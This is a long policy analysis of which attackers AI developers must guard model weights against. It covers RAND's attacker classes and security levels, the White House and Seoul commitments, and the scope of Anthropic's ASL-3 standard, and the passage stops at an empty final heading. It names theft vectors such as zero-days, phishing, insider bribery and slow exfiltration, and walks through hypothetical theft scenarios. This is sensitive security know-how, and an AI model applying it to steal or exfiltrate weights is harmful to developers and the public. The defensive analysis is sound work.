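# Which Attackers AI Developers Must Defend Against Under Their Own Policies and the Law

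## How a security rule defines the attackers it covers

Most of the leading companies that build advanced AI models have published policies on how they guard files worth stealing, and some governments now write similar duties into law. The attacker scope of such a policy or law is the set of attackers that the developer must be able to resist. It can be limited to lone hobbyists or extend to the intelligence services of the largest powers, and some rules don't specify it. The scope largely determines what the developer has to build and whether a particular theft means that the developer failed to comply.

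### What a thief gains

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. RAND, a non-profit research organisation in the United States, published a report on protecting them, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), and developers and standard-writers have used its terms ever since.

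RAND singled out the weights because nearly all the investment in a model is concentrated in them. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Running a finished model cost, by RAND's estimate at the time, less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but RAND thought an attacker might work that out from the weights.

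A stolen copy also escapes the developer's safeguards. Filters that block dangerous requests, staff who watch for abuse, and the power to close an account work only when people use the model through the developer's servers. The model is also trained to refuse certain requests, but someone who has the weights can train it to stop refusing. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives this loss of safeguards as its reason for guarding the weights of models with dangerous abilities. The developer also cannot recall a stolen copy. RAND knew of one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked permanently, and pointed to a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

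Risks of this kind led developers to write frontier safety frameworks, published policies that tie a model's safeguards to what it can do. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company tried it that September. By 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve such policies. These frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model requires stronger protection. For example, a model reaches one of Google's thresholds when it can fully automate the work of any Google team working to improve AI.

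A developer's promise to keep the weights "secure" once a model crosses such a line tells an outsider little unless the developer also specifies which attackers the security can stop. RAND lists several American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches. Each could fairly have called its security strong.

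RAND also saw a problem with letting each company's security team decide what protection it needs. General security frameworks increasingly let organisations define their own needs, so different organisations can reach very different conclusions about what robust protection requires. This does little harm when a firm risks only its own money. But when the theft of a model could hurt people outside the company, the public has a stake in how well the model is protected and needs some way to compare what different companies mean by "secure".

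### RAND's five classes of attack

RAND sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, to allow comparison. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report, reprints the full definitions. The figures are rough ceilings, so an operation belongs to a class if it is about as capable as the team in the table, or somewhat less.

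| Class | RAND's title | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access to the target |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million (an insider has far less) | Major attack infrastructure, or the insider's own access |
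| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades |

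A team of ten with $1 million and a team of a hundred with $10 million both have $100,000 per person, so money alone does not separate the classes. An OC4 team also has the backing of a government, which can intercept communications and give the attackers legal cover.

The classes describe operations, so one attacker can fall into several. A capable hacker group counts as OC2 when it attacks widely or with little interest in the victim, and can reach OC3 when it puts its full effort into a target. The most capable countries can mount OC4 operations more than 100 times a year but reserve OC5 for a few of their highest priorities. RAND meant titles such as "cybercrime syndicates" only as illustrations and gave the definitions precedence. A small, low-budget operation can therefore fall into OC3 even if a government ordered it.

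OC3 awkwardly combines a ten-person hacking crew with a disgruntled employee who may have little money or skill at breaking in but already has inside access. RAND grouped them because robust defence against either takes a similar investment, though it acknowledged that the measures only partly overlap.

### How RAND built the scale

RAND interviewed 32 experts: six government specialists in national security, six from the security industry, fourteen senior staff of frontier AI companies (eight of them in security), four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. More than half had experience inside frontier AI companies and knew the systems in question. Some of them also had an interest in how much protection was called necessary, because the industry would have to pay for it.

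RAND drew on the interviews and the literature to compile 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. They include cracking passwords, exploiting unpatched software, bribing staff, planting a job candidate, picking up a computer's stray electromagnetic emissions and seizing the site by military force. RAND included a vector if it found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought the method new but likely, or if several of them described uses that had never become public.

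The experts then rated how feasible each vector was for each class of attack, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score estimates the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with only basic defences, if carried out by the member of the class best at that kind of attack. Success means substantial progress toward the weights, which can fall well short of stealing them. Most experts commented on a minority of the vectors, and many answers were not numbers that could be averaged, so RAND used what it called a conceptual "center of mass" of their opinions.

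Eight of the 38 vectors scored 1 for every class up to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5. A company whose plan stops below OC4, covering only criminals and insiders, can leave those eight unguarded and still comply with the plan. RAND suspected that many companies were not considering these vectors.

The experts mostly agreed on what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do but disagreed more about OC4 and OC5, the top of the scale. They disagreed especially about side-channel attacks, such as reading stray emissions, and about whether an attacker can draw on a large stock of zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the program's maker. Thin public evidence is surely part of the reason. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state operations they knew of had never become public, and RAND advised treating its own scores as possible underestimates. The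 scale is therefore more reliable for the criminals whom most developers already promise to stop than for the states at the center of the dispute.

### Five levels of defence

RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand a corresponding class of attack. An SL1 system can likely thwart amateur attempts, an SL2 system most professional opportunistic efforts, an SL3 system crime syndicates or insiders, and an SL4 system most standard operations by leading state services. An SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" by the strongest of those services. These definitions don't guarantee protection, so a developer that reaches a level can still lose its weights to an attacker of the matching class.

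RAND also drew up benchmark controls for each level, with each list building on the one below. SL2 keeps the weights on servers and off laptops but makes no provision for insiders, whom RAND considered one of the biggest risks to a company at that stage. At SL3, authorised staff can reach the weights only through a software interface that makes copying hard, and an intruder has to get through two independent layers of defence. SL4 has four layers and moves critical protections from software into hardware, such as a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that store the weights. SL5 has eight layers and keeps the weights on a network with no connection to the outside world, except for copies in production use. RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024.

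The experts disagreed about these lists much as they had about the attackers. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3. On the two highest levels, some thought the SL3 controls would already stop any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND offered the benchmarks as information for security teams and said they were not a standard or a compliance regime. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has since set out a standard for the top level, intended to defend against the strongest attacker RAND defined.

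RAND's 2024 report covers the theft of weights, but not tampering with a model or the loss of the research behind it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the same five attacker classes to algorithmic insights, their term for the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. With the help of 20 experts, they identified 44 attack vectors, six of them specific to insights, such as looking over a researcher's shoulder or drawing a researcher into conversation. Insights are harder to contain than weights, which fill terabytes and can stay on a few guarded servers, because a valuable idea may be short enough to overhear at a party. The experts therefore rated several vectors, including exposed passwords and former employees, as feasible even for OC1 amateurs.

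Stolen weights give a thief a working model immediately, while a stolen insight can help a thief build better models for years, provided there are computers and engineers to act on it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company could reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. A company that claims to have reached "SL4" therefore also needs to say what it is protecting at that level.

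### Four ways to set the scope

A security rule can define the attackers it covers by naming groups of them. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, described its ASL-3 security measures as protection against non-state attackers. Outsiders find this kind of definition the easiest to understand, but it depends on knowing who an attacker is.

A rule can instead name a capability tier. Google recommends a numbered security level, modelled on RAND's, for most of its thresholds. It has also added "Security Level 2+", which is SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state outsiders. Google adopted RAND's goals for each level but expressly not its benchmark controls, so two companies at "level 3" may have quite different controls. A policy can also name a tier without committing the company to it. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*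 (2026), the phrase "roughly in line with RAND SL4" appears in a column of recommendations for the whole industry, separate from the column of the company's own plans.

A rule can also prescribe specific controls, such as encrypting the weights, installing updates within a set number of days, and requiring two people to approve any access. Such a rule need not mention an attacker, though its author presumably had one in mind. RAND's benchmarks would become a rule of this kind if a legislature copied them into a statute.

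The loosest rules require "reasonable" or "adequate" security without naming an attacker. Google's framework also includes this kind of rule, as an alternative to its own tiers. The company may accept security below the recommended level if it judges the protection adequate, for instance because it matches what other companies apply to models with similar abilities. In that case, the standard is whatever the rest of the industry does, regardless of which attackers that would stop.

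RAND saw risks in both very flexible and very prescriptive security frameworks. A company can follow a very flexible framework faithfully and still be insecure because nothing in it is concrete enough to help. A very prescriptive one can lead a security team to focus on the listed requirements instead of the company's real weaknesses.

A hypothetical intrusion shows how much the four forms can differ. A foreign intelligence service hires a private firm to steal one developer's weights. Eight hackers at the firm have three months and $600,000, but the service lends them no wiretaps or agents. They find a zero-day in the developer's remote-access software, take over the session of an engineer who already has approval to use the weights, and copy the files out slowly over several weeks. The developer had installed every update on time and required two people to approve access.

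Suppose the developer had promised to stop non-state attackers but not states. It would have kept that promise, because the hackers were working for a state. If the same eight people had taken the same route to sell the weights, the developer would have broken it. Whether the developer kept its promise therefore depends on whether a state was paying the hackers, which investigators may need months to establish and may never learn.

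If the developer promised SL3, the client's identity hardly matters. Eight people with three months and $600,000 fit within OC3, so the developer had promised to withstand this attack. One successful theft does not prove that the developer broke its promise, since an SL3 system only "likely" thwarts such operations, but the developer now has to explain why nobody noticed weeks of copying. If the intelligence service had lent its wiretaps, the same theft might have counted as OC4, which the promise does not cover.

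The developer would have complied with a rule that required prompt updates and two-person approval. The software's maker had not discovered the flaw, so there was no update to install, and two people had approved the engineer's access. If the rule had also required a cap on outgoing data, for example, the developer would have violated it. In both cases, compliance can be judged without knowing anything about the hackers.

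Under a duty of "reasonable" security, a regulator or court decides after an attack whether the developer should have defended against it. It would probably consider how foreseeable the attack was, what it would have cost to prevent, and what comparable companies were doing. For example, a developer that left a route open for outgoing data has a good chance of being found to have met the duty if every rival had done the same, but a much worse chance if two of them had closed that route the year before.

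### Attackers covered, attackers stopped, attackers who come

People debating these rules often fail to distinguish between the attackers a policy covers, the attackers a company can stop, and the attackers who will target the company.

A company may stop more attackers than it promises to. Google notes that its security may often exceed the levels its framework recommends, so a policy that leaves out states doesn't prove that a state could break in. A company may also promise more than it can deliver, which is hard for outsiders to detect before something goes wrong. The shortfall is publicly known at SL5, the top of the scale. The Institute for Security and Technology, which is working to make SL5 attainable, writes in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practice at frontier developers is below that level. It expects this to remain true until after AI research is automated,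 unless something changes.

The attackers a company actually faces may not match either list. Leaving states out of a policy doesn't stop them from attacking, and persistent attackers can try more than once. RAND's feasibility scores are for a single operation, and RAND pointed out that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. If a company stops 95 percent of attempts of a certain kind, and each attempt is independent of the others, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent.

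Attackers can also move between classes. RAND's scores describe what was feasible in 2024, and Sella Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, expects AI models to give poorly resourced attackers increasing power. The definitions in the 2024 report, of which Nevo was the lead author, already allow for this because they compare an operation with what a team of a given size could do. An amateur whose AI agents did the work of ten professionals would in effect be mounting an OC3 operation on an OC1 budget. With each new generation of models, a promise to stop all non-state attackers would then become harder to keep, and a promise to meet SL2 would cover fewer of the people likely to attack.

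## The 2023 White House and 2024 Seoul commitments, which name no outside attacker

On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments that the Biden White House had sought, on subjects from safety testing to watermarks. This was the first time the largest AI developers jointly promised a government that they would protect their model weights. The law firm Jones Day's *Leading Technology Companies Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) describes the commitments as non-binding. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined on September 12, 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024.

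### The White House security clause

The third commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) is to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". The text below it requires a signatory to limit access to the weights to people who need it for their job, set up a "robust" programme for detecting insider threats, and keep the weights in an "appropriately secure environment".

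The July version of the clause on weights applied only to models more powerful than any then released, such as GPT-4 or Claude 2. Read literally, it did not cover the best models the companies already had. For the companies that joined in September, the White House changed the threshold to any model more powerful than the company's own best. Neither version covers tampering or the research behind a model.

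The clause names only insiders as attackers. "Cybersecurity" implies outside attackers too, but they could be anyone from a teenager to a military intelligence service. The introduction to the commitments lists national security among the reasons for protecting models, so the drafters may well have had foreign governments in mind, but the clause doesn't mention them.

The White House could have listed the kinds of thieves that companies should defend against. Its commitment on testing has a similar list of dangers to look for, including biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and models that copy themselves. RAND had not yet published its five classes of attack, but security professionals had distinguished criminals from states for years.

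"Invest in" commits a company to effort but sets no amount or result, so any real spending arguably satisfies it. The specific duties require more, though the words "robust" and "appropriately" leave most of the judgement to the company. The insider programme has a rough standard, because it must be consistent with the protection that the company gives its most valuable trade secrets. A company that protects its trade secrets poorly can therefore protect its weights just as poorly and still meet that standard.

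In the drafters' defence, they wanted commitments quickly and didn't present them as a substitute for law. The White House called the commitments "only a first step" and wrote that new laws and enforcement would have to follow.

### What Seoul repeated and what it added

Britain and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on May 21, 2024, the opening day of a summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists sixteen signatories. Nine of them, the original seven plus Cohere and IBM, had already signed the White House commitments. The other seven were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, Zhipu from China, and Elon Musk's xAI. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined on February 7, 2025, as MLex (2025) reported,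 which brought the total to twenty.

The Seoul commitments, reproduced in the AI policy archive AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), repeat the White House wording on investing in safeguards for proprietary and unreleased weights. They list this as one of several "current best practices" that the companies undertake to follow. They omit the specific White House duties on access, insider detection and secure storage, but they cover somewhat more models, since they apply to those that match the most advanced ones as well as those that exceed them.

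The main addition was a duty to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in early 2025. Each company had to set thresholds at which the risk from a model would become intolerable and explain how it would keep risks below them, with measures including "robust security controls for unreleased model weights". It also had to describe what it would do if it could not keep risks that low, which in the extreme case meant not developing or deploying the model.

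Each company therefore had to write a security plan but could choose which attackers to plan for. One company could prepare for criminals and another for the Chinese or American intelligence services, and both would have met their Seoul commitments.

The Seoul commitments can also be read more strictly, as covering every attacker who could push a model's risk past the company's thresholds. The companies promised to continue with a model only if the remaining risk stayed below those thresholds. If a state could easily steal a model, and the theft would push the risk too high, the company would have to stop the state or give up the model. But the company both defines the thresholds and estimates the risk, so it can avoid this obligation by judging a theft by a state unlikely or tolerable. Governments were to have a say in the thresholds only "as appropriate".

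The Seoul text also allows a company's approach to "evolve" as long as the company explains the change publicly. A developer that promised in 2025 to defend against state attackers and withdrew the promise in 2026 would still comply with the Seoul terms if it published its reasons.

The Seoul commitments may omit states as attackers partly because the signatories came from the United States, China, the United Arab Emirates and several other countries. The commitments call for each company to consult its home government, and a clause about hostile intelligence services would have been awkward to negotiate when some of those services belonged to other signatories' home governments.

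### A robbed company and a frugal one

Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year on security. It gives only forty engineers access to the weights, monitors its staff and stores everything on hardened servers. A foreign intelligence service breaks in anyway and copies the weights. The developer has kept its White House commitment, because it invested in security and took each of the specific measures required. A critic could argue that the servers were not "appropriately" secure, but the clause doesn't specify which attackers they must be secure against. Whether the developer has kept its Seoul commitments depends on its own framework. If that framework covers only criminals, the developer has probably kept them too.

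Suppose another developer employs one security engineer, has no programme for detecting insider threats, and lets most of its technical staff copy the weights. It has broken the White House commitment even if nobody ever tries to steal them. But it could repair much of the breach cheaply by cutting the access list and buying some monitoring software, and an outsider would struggle to show that the result was not "robust". Outsiders would also struggle to find out about any of this, since the White House required no report on security. Under the Seoul commitments, the company would at least have to publish a framework, and a weak one might attract criticism.

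Because the commitments name no attacker, nobody can say how much investment the companies promised. Whether a company's effort is enough depends on whom it is defending against. A security budget of $5 million might be more than enough against an amateur but far too little against a state's top-priority operation. It is still reasonable to judge a company by its effort, since a developer doesn't control who attacks it. The developer with the most valuable model will probably attract the most capable thieves, so a rule that punished every theft could punish the more careful company.

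### Scoring the companies

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen White House signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the wording of the commitments. A company earned a point if its own publications, gathered by December 31, 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team discussed the rest.

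Companies earned an average of 52 percent of the points. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple lowest, with 13 percent, though Apple had signed only about five months before the cut-off. Weight security had the lowest average score of the eight commitments, at 17 percent. Its three indicators correspond to the specific duties in the White House clause.

| Company | Security practices for weights | Insider threat detection | Access limited to those who need it | Score |
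|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | 67% |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | 33% |
| Google | No | No | Yes | 33% |
| Eleven others | No | No | No | 0% |

The eleven were Adobe, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Insiders are the only attackers the clause names, and only Anthropic had published evidence of a programme to detect them.

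The researchers marked "no" in the table when they found too little public evidence, so a "no" does not show that the company did nothing. The companies had not promised to publish anything about their security, and some had good reason not to. Google earned no point for its security practices because it had released no information about protecting the weights of its Gemini models, yet RAND counts it among the organisations that have invested heavily in security. IBM and Nvidia sell security services to customers but had not clearly disclosed that they used the same protections when training their own models.

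Some zeros also mean little because there was little to steal. Several signatories barely develop models, and Meta was scored on Llama 3.3, which belongs to a family that Meta releases openly. For watermarking, by contrast, Wang and colleagues automatically gave the points to companies that made no audio or images, which helped lift that commitment's average to 92 percent. The gap between that average and the 17 percent for security therefore exaggerates how much worse the companies did on security.

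However, the need for secrecy is a weaker excuse for limited disclosure than it looks. Wang and colleagues accept that fully describing a company's defences could help a thief, but note that at least one company had met each of the three indicators. The others could presumably have disclosed as much without great danger.

Full marks would not have shown which attackers a company could stop, because the researchers took the indicators from a clause that doesn't address that. Anthropic, for example, earned its point for security practices with measures such as requiring two people to approve sensitive actions. An outsider can't tell from this whether Anthropic expected that control to hold against a criminal gang or a state. The researchers recommended that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. For weight security, a specific goal would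 have to specify which attacker the company must stop.

### What became of the promises

The companies intended the White House commitments to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. The text doesn't specify whose regulations count or who decides. The government that had asked for the commitments left office in January 2025, but the change of administration was not an end date. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) is now archived under the label "frozen in time".

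By early March 2025, Anthropic had removed the commitments from its website. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, noticed the change, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company still intended to honour them. Anthropic has since published a separate framework for complying with California's SB 53 and other rules, and it covers the protection of model weights. A company in that position could argue that regulation has at least partly replaced the 2023 promise.

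The Seoul commitments left a larger written record than the White House commitments, because they required each company to produce a document. Many companies produced theirs late or incomplete. Shortly after the Paris summit, The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of the original sixteen signatories, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not met every part of the promise. By December 2025, METR had counted twelve frameworks, all from the twenty signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

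All of the twelve frameworks except Naver's deal with the security of model weights. Every signatory had agreed not to develop a model whose risks it could not contain, but only eight of the frameworks contain conditions for halting development. New laws increasingly build the frameworks into reporting requirements, as *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes.

Companies that did write down the promise to stop have also retreated from it. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause near dangerous thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). This matters for theft as well as misuse because, under the stricter reading of the Seoul text, a company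 would have to stop if it could not protect a dangerous model from a state.

In July 2026, Anthropic still cited the Seoul commitments under risk assessment on a page that matches its practices to its pledges. It listed a G7 code of conduct and an industry group called the Trusted Tech Alliance under cybersecurity, and it connected the commitments from the 2026 New Delhi summit to economic research and wider access to models.

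## The line between non-state and state attackers in Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Two months after signing the White House commitments, Anthropic published a policy that specified which attackers its security had to stop. In October 2024, it expanded this into a list of which groups of attackers were in scope and which were not. No other developer has published such an explicit list.

The list belongs to the ASL-3 Security Standard. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, a set of safeguards that Anthropic applies once a model crosses a capability threshold. The baseline, ASL-2, must stop most opportunistic attackers. A model needs ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model also needs ASL-3 security if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher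 at Anthropic. Anthropic must then be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal the model's weights.

### The groups on each side

The table follows Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the version in force when the company first applied the standard to a model.

| Attackers | In scope? |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists | Yes |
| Criminal hacker groups and organised cybercrime groups | Yes |
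| Terrorist organisations | Yes |
| Corporate espionage teams | Yes |
| Employees | Yes, except sophisticated insiders and those a state has compromised |
| State-sponsored programmes using broad, untargeted techniques | Yes |
| State-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic | No |
| About ten non-state actors with state-level resources or backing that can develop novel attack chains using zero-days | No |

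An attack chain is the series of steps an intruder takes to get from initial access to the model's weights. It is novel if defenders have not seen it before.

The list includes criminals, terrorists, hacktivists and corporate spies regardless of their methods. For state attackers, Anthropic considers both whether the attack singles out the company and whether the technique is new. These two tests usually give the same result. For example, a stock phishing email sent to thousands of firms is neither targeted nor new, and an exploit written for Anthropic's own systems is both.

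A state could send an ordinary phishing email to one Anthropic engineer. That attack is out of scope because it specifically targets the company, even though the technique isn't new. A state could also use a new zero-day against every customer of a popular program. That attack doesn't fit the exclusion because it isn't targeted, but it doesn't fit the in-scope clause either, because that clause rules out novel attack chains. Read literally, the standard covers a state attack only if it is neither targeted nor novel.

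Anthropic doesn't name the ten or so non-state actors or define "state-level" resources, so an outsider can't tell whether a particular group is one of those actors.

### Five hypothetical attacks

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes zero-day attacks by states and the ten or so state-backed groups, but not those by ordinary criminals. For example, the standard covers an attack in which a ransomware gang with no government ties buys a zero-day in Anthropic's remote-access software for $500,000 and uses it to reach the model weights.

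Suppose a military intelligence service sends the same fake login page to 40,000 people at technology companies, and an Anthropic engineer enters a password. Anthropic's standard covers the attack up to this point. The operators then notice whose password they have and write new malware for Anthropic's internal systems. The attack is now targeted and uses a novel attack chain, so the standard arguably doesn't cover what the service does from then on.

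A third attacker, also a state service, spends $20,000 on ordinary phishing emails to three Anthropic employees. The standard does not cover this attack, though it would cover the same emails from a criminal. RAND's scale ranks operations by their resources and skill, and would put both attacks in the same low class. The exclusion probably makes little difference to protection here, because defences that stop the criminal should also stop the state.

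A criminal gang with a state patron is harder to classify. If a country's security service only shields the gang from arrest in return for favours, the gang is probably still an organised cybercrime group, and so in scope. If the service orders it to steal Claude's weights, the gang is working for a state programme that targets Anthropic, and is out of scope. But suppose the service gives the gang a ready-made zero-day exploit, and the gang decides on its own to attack Anthropic. On a literal reading, the gang stays in scope, because no state chose the target and the gang has not shown that it can develop such an attack itself. Anthropic could answer that the gang is one of the ten non-state groups the standard excludes.

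Former intelligence officers hired by a rival company to break in would be a corporate espionage team, which is in scope, although a rich enough rival might count as having state-level resources. It is less clear whether the standard covers rivals that run Anthropic's models on their own servers, as some cloud companies do. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a forum post from November 2025, argues that "corporate espionage teams" must include teams at those companies, that Anthropic probably couldn't withstand them, and that it was therefore probably violating its own policy. A commenter who referred to the policy as "our RSP" replied that a May 2025 revision had put this threat out of scope, but the post's author disagreed. The revision was about insiders, so the dispute depends partly on whether a cloud company's staff count as insiders at Anthropic.

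### What Anthropic promised in 2023

In version 1.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2023) set two goals for ASL-3 security. Non-state attackers should be unlikely to steal the weights, and advanced attackers such as states should be unable to steal them "without significant expense". In an appendix, Anthropic called for "some defense against state-level attackers". A footnote already excluded from the first goal about ten non-state actors with state-level resources or backing. Anthropic said it would consider measures against them, and against states, at higher safety levels.

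"Significant expense" is a weak standard, since a sum that would ruin a gang may be trivial to an intelligence service. Still, if a state had stolen the weights of an ASL-3 model for $20,000, Anthropic would have found it hard to claim that it had met its goal. Under the 2024 list, the same targeted theft would not violate Anthropic's commitments.

Anthropic's changelog says the October 2024 rewrite "clarified" which actors were in scope. That description is fair for the ten groups, which were already out of scope, and for broad state campaigns, which the new text expressly included. But Anthropic also withdrew a modest commitment on targeted attacks by states.

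The rewrite also changed how Anthropic would show that it met the standard. Version 1.0 committed the company to measures such as searching its premises for intrusions and giving staff only indirect access to the weights. The 2024 version replaced most of these with broader criteria: a credible analysis of the threats, alignment with recognised security frameworks, audits, and equivalent protection at outside partners. Anthropic (2026) keeps a list of planned controls on its policy page, dated the same day as the 2024 version, but labels it non-binding. The list includes sweeping its offices for surveillance devices and using fake model weights as bait for intruders.

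One critic in an online discussion among people who follow AI safety complained that Anthropic had replaced concrete measures with themes and had never published the fuller list of controls it promised in 2023. Another reader replied that the new text was more precise where it mattered most, because it specified which groups the company had to stop. The critic later decided that committing early to particular controls would waste effort, since nobody yet knew which ones would matter. The new text made it easier to say which thefts would count as failures, but harder to check the defences before a theft happened.

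### The argument that states would gain little

Anthropic justifies the exclusions by saying that further testing "should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". This argument assumes that the excluded groups would gain little from the model, that tests can establish this, and that the company can safely ignore thieves who would gain little.

The first premise is most plausible for biological and chemical weapons. ASL-3 responds to the danger that a model will give novices knowledge they lack. A government with a weapons programme already employs specialists, who may learn little from a model that can bring a science graduate up to a dangerous level. Anthropic had expected since 2023 that AI would first raise the risk from non-state attackers.

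The company also set a threshold, CBRN-4, to detect when this stops being true. A model reaches CBRN-4 when it can substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Anthropic defines this as enabling a team with the skills of newly qualified biology PhDs to approach the abilities of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. Choosing a moderate programme was sensible, because a country that is excellent at hacking may be mediocre at biology. A model that reached CBRN-4 would need the next level of security, ASL-4.

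The reasoning is weaker for the ten non-state groups. Anthropic identifies them by their ability to build zero-day attacks, which doesn't show that they know anything about viruses or nerve agents. Skilled hackers might learn as much from the model as other novices in those fields. State-level resources would let a group hire scientists, and a patron might lend it some, but this is a guess, since outsiders don't know which groups these are.

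### Other uses for a stolen model

A state may want the weights for something other than weapons of mass destruction, most obviously hacking. Version 2.2 lists cyber operations as a capability that needs investigation but sets no threshold for it. Anthropic's reasons were that the right threshold was unclear and that the same abilities might help defenders. A model could therefore greatly help a state's hackers without crossing any threshold that requires stronger security. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's latest risk assessment, notes that offensive cyber still has no threat model or threshold in the policy, though it accounted for more of the changes in the assessment than any other subject.

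Some evidence also suggests that attackers find Claude useful. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse of Claude from December 2025 to August 2026 and tries to measure how much more harm people did with AI than they would have done without it. Anthropic concluded that AI lets attackers work faster and more widely with fewer resources. According to the broadcaster WDBO, the misusers included state-sponsored groups spreading propaganda. Anthropic could detect and stop this misuse because it took place on the company's own services, but a state that ran its own copy of Claude would get the same help without that monitoring.

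Anthropic can reply that its policy only ever dealt with catastrophes, which it defined in 2023 as events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Propaganda and ordinary espionage fall short of that. A state can also already run openly released models in private, so stealing Claude would give it only the capabilities those models lack. This is a reasonable defence of the policy's scope, but it is less convincing as a claim about "harm" in general, which is the word Anthropic used. A large enough cyberattack would also be a catastrophe by Anthropic's own definition.

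A state might also use a stolen model to speed up its own AI research. Anthropic warned in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, that automated research under human control could disrupt the balance of power between nations. But it thought its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, was far from able to fully automate such work. On that view, states gain little this way for now, and the exclusion has to end when the models improve.

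### How much the tests can show

The second premise depends on the capability tests, which Anthropic tried to design so that they would not underestimate what a model can do. Testers have to assume that someone may steal the weights, so they test versions of the model without safety training. They also leave a margin for improvements that a thief might make in the following months.

That margin fits a thief with fewer resources than a state. Anthropic allows for techniques available to a "moderately resourced group", which excludes anything needing large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. An intelligence service could have both. In another provision, Anthropic tells testers to consider the resources of realistic attackers, which could include a state's, but it admits that estimating how far anyone could improve a stolen model is very difficult. The thief also keeps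 the weights permanently, so a model that is no use to a weapons programme when it is stolen might be of some use two years later, with better tools around it.

Anthropic's confidence in its tests has declined as its models have improved. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models could automate an entry-level researcher's work, and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. In its Risk Report that month, it judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced actors produce novel chemical or biological weapons, and rated the overall risk from such weapons as low, "but with substantial uncertainty". The judgement about Opus 4.6 may well be correct, but the phrase "should confirm" implied firmer evidence.

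### What happens to the weights after a theft

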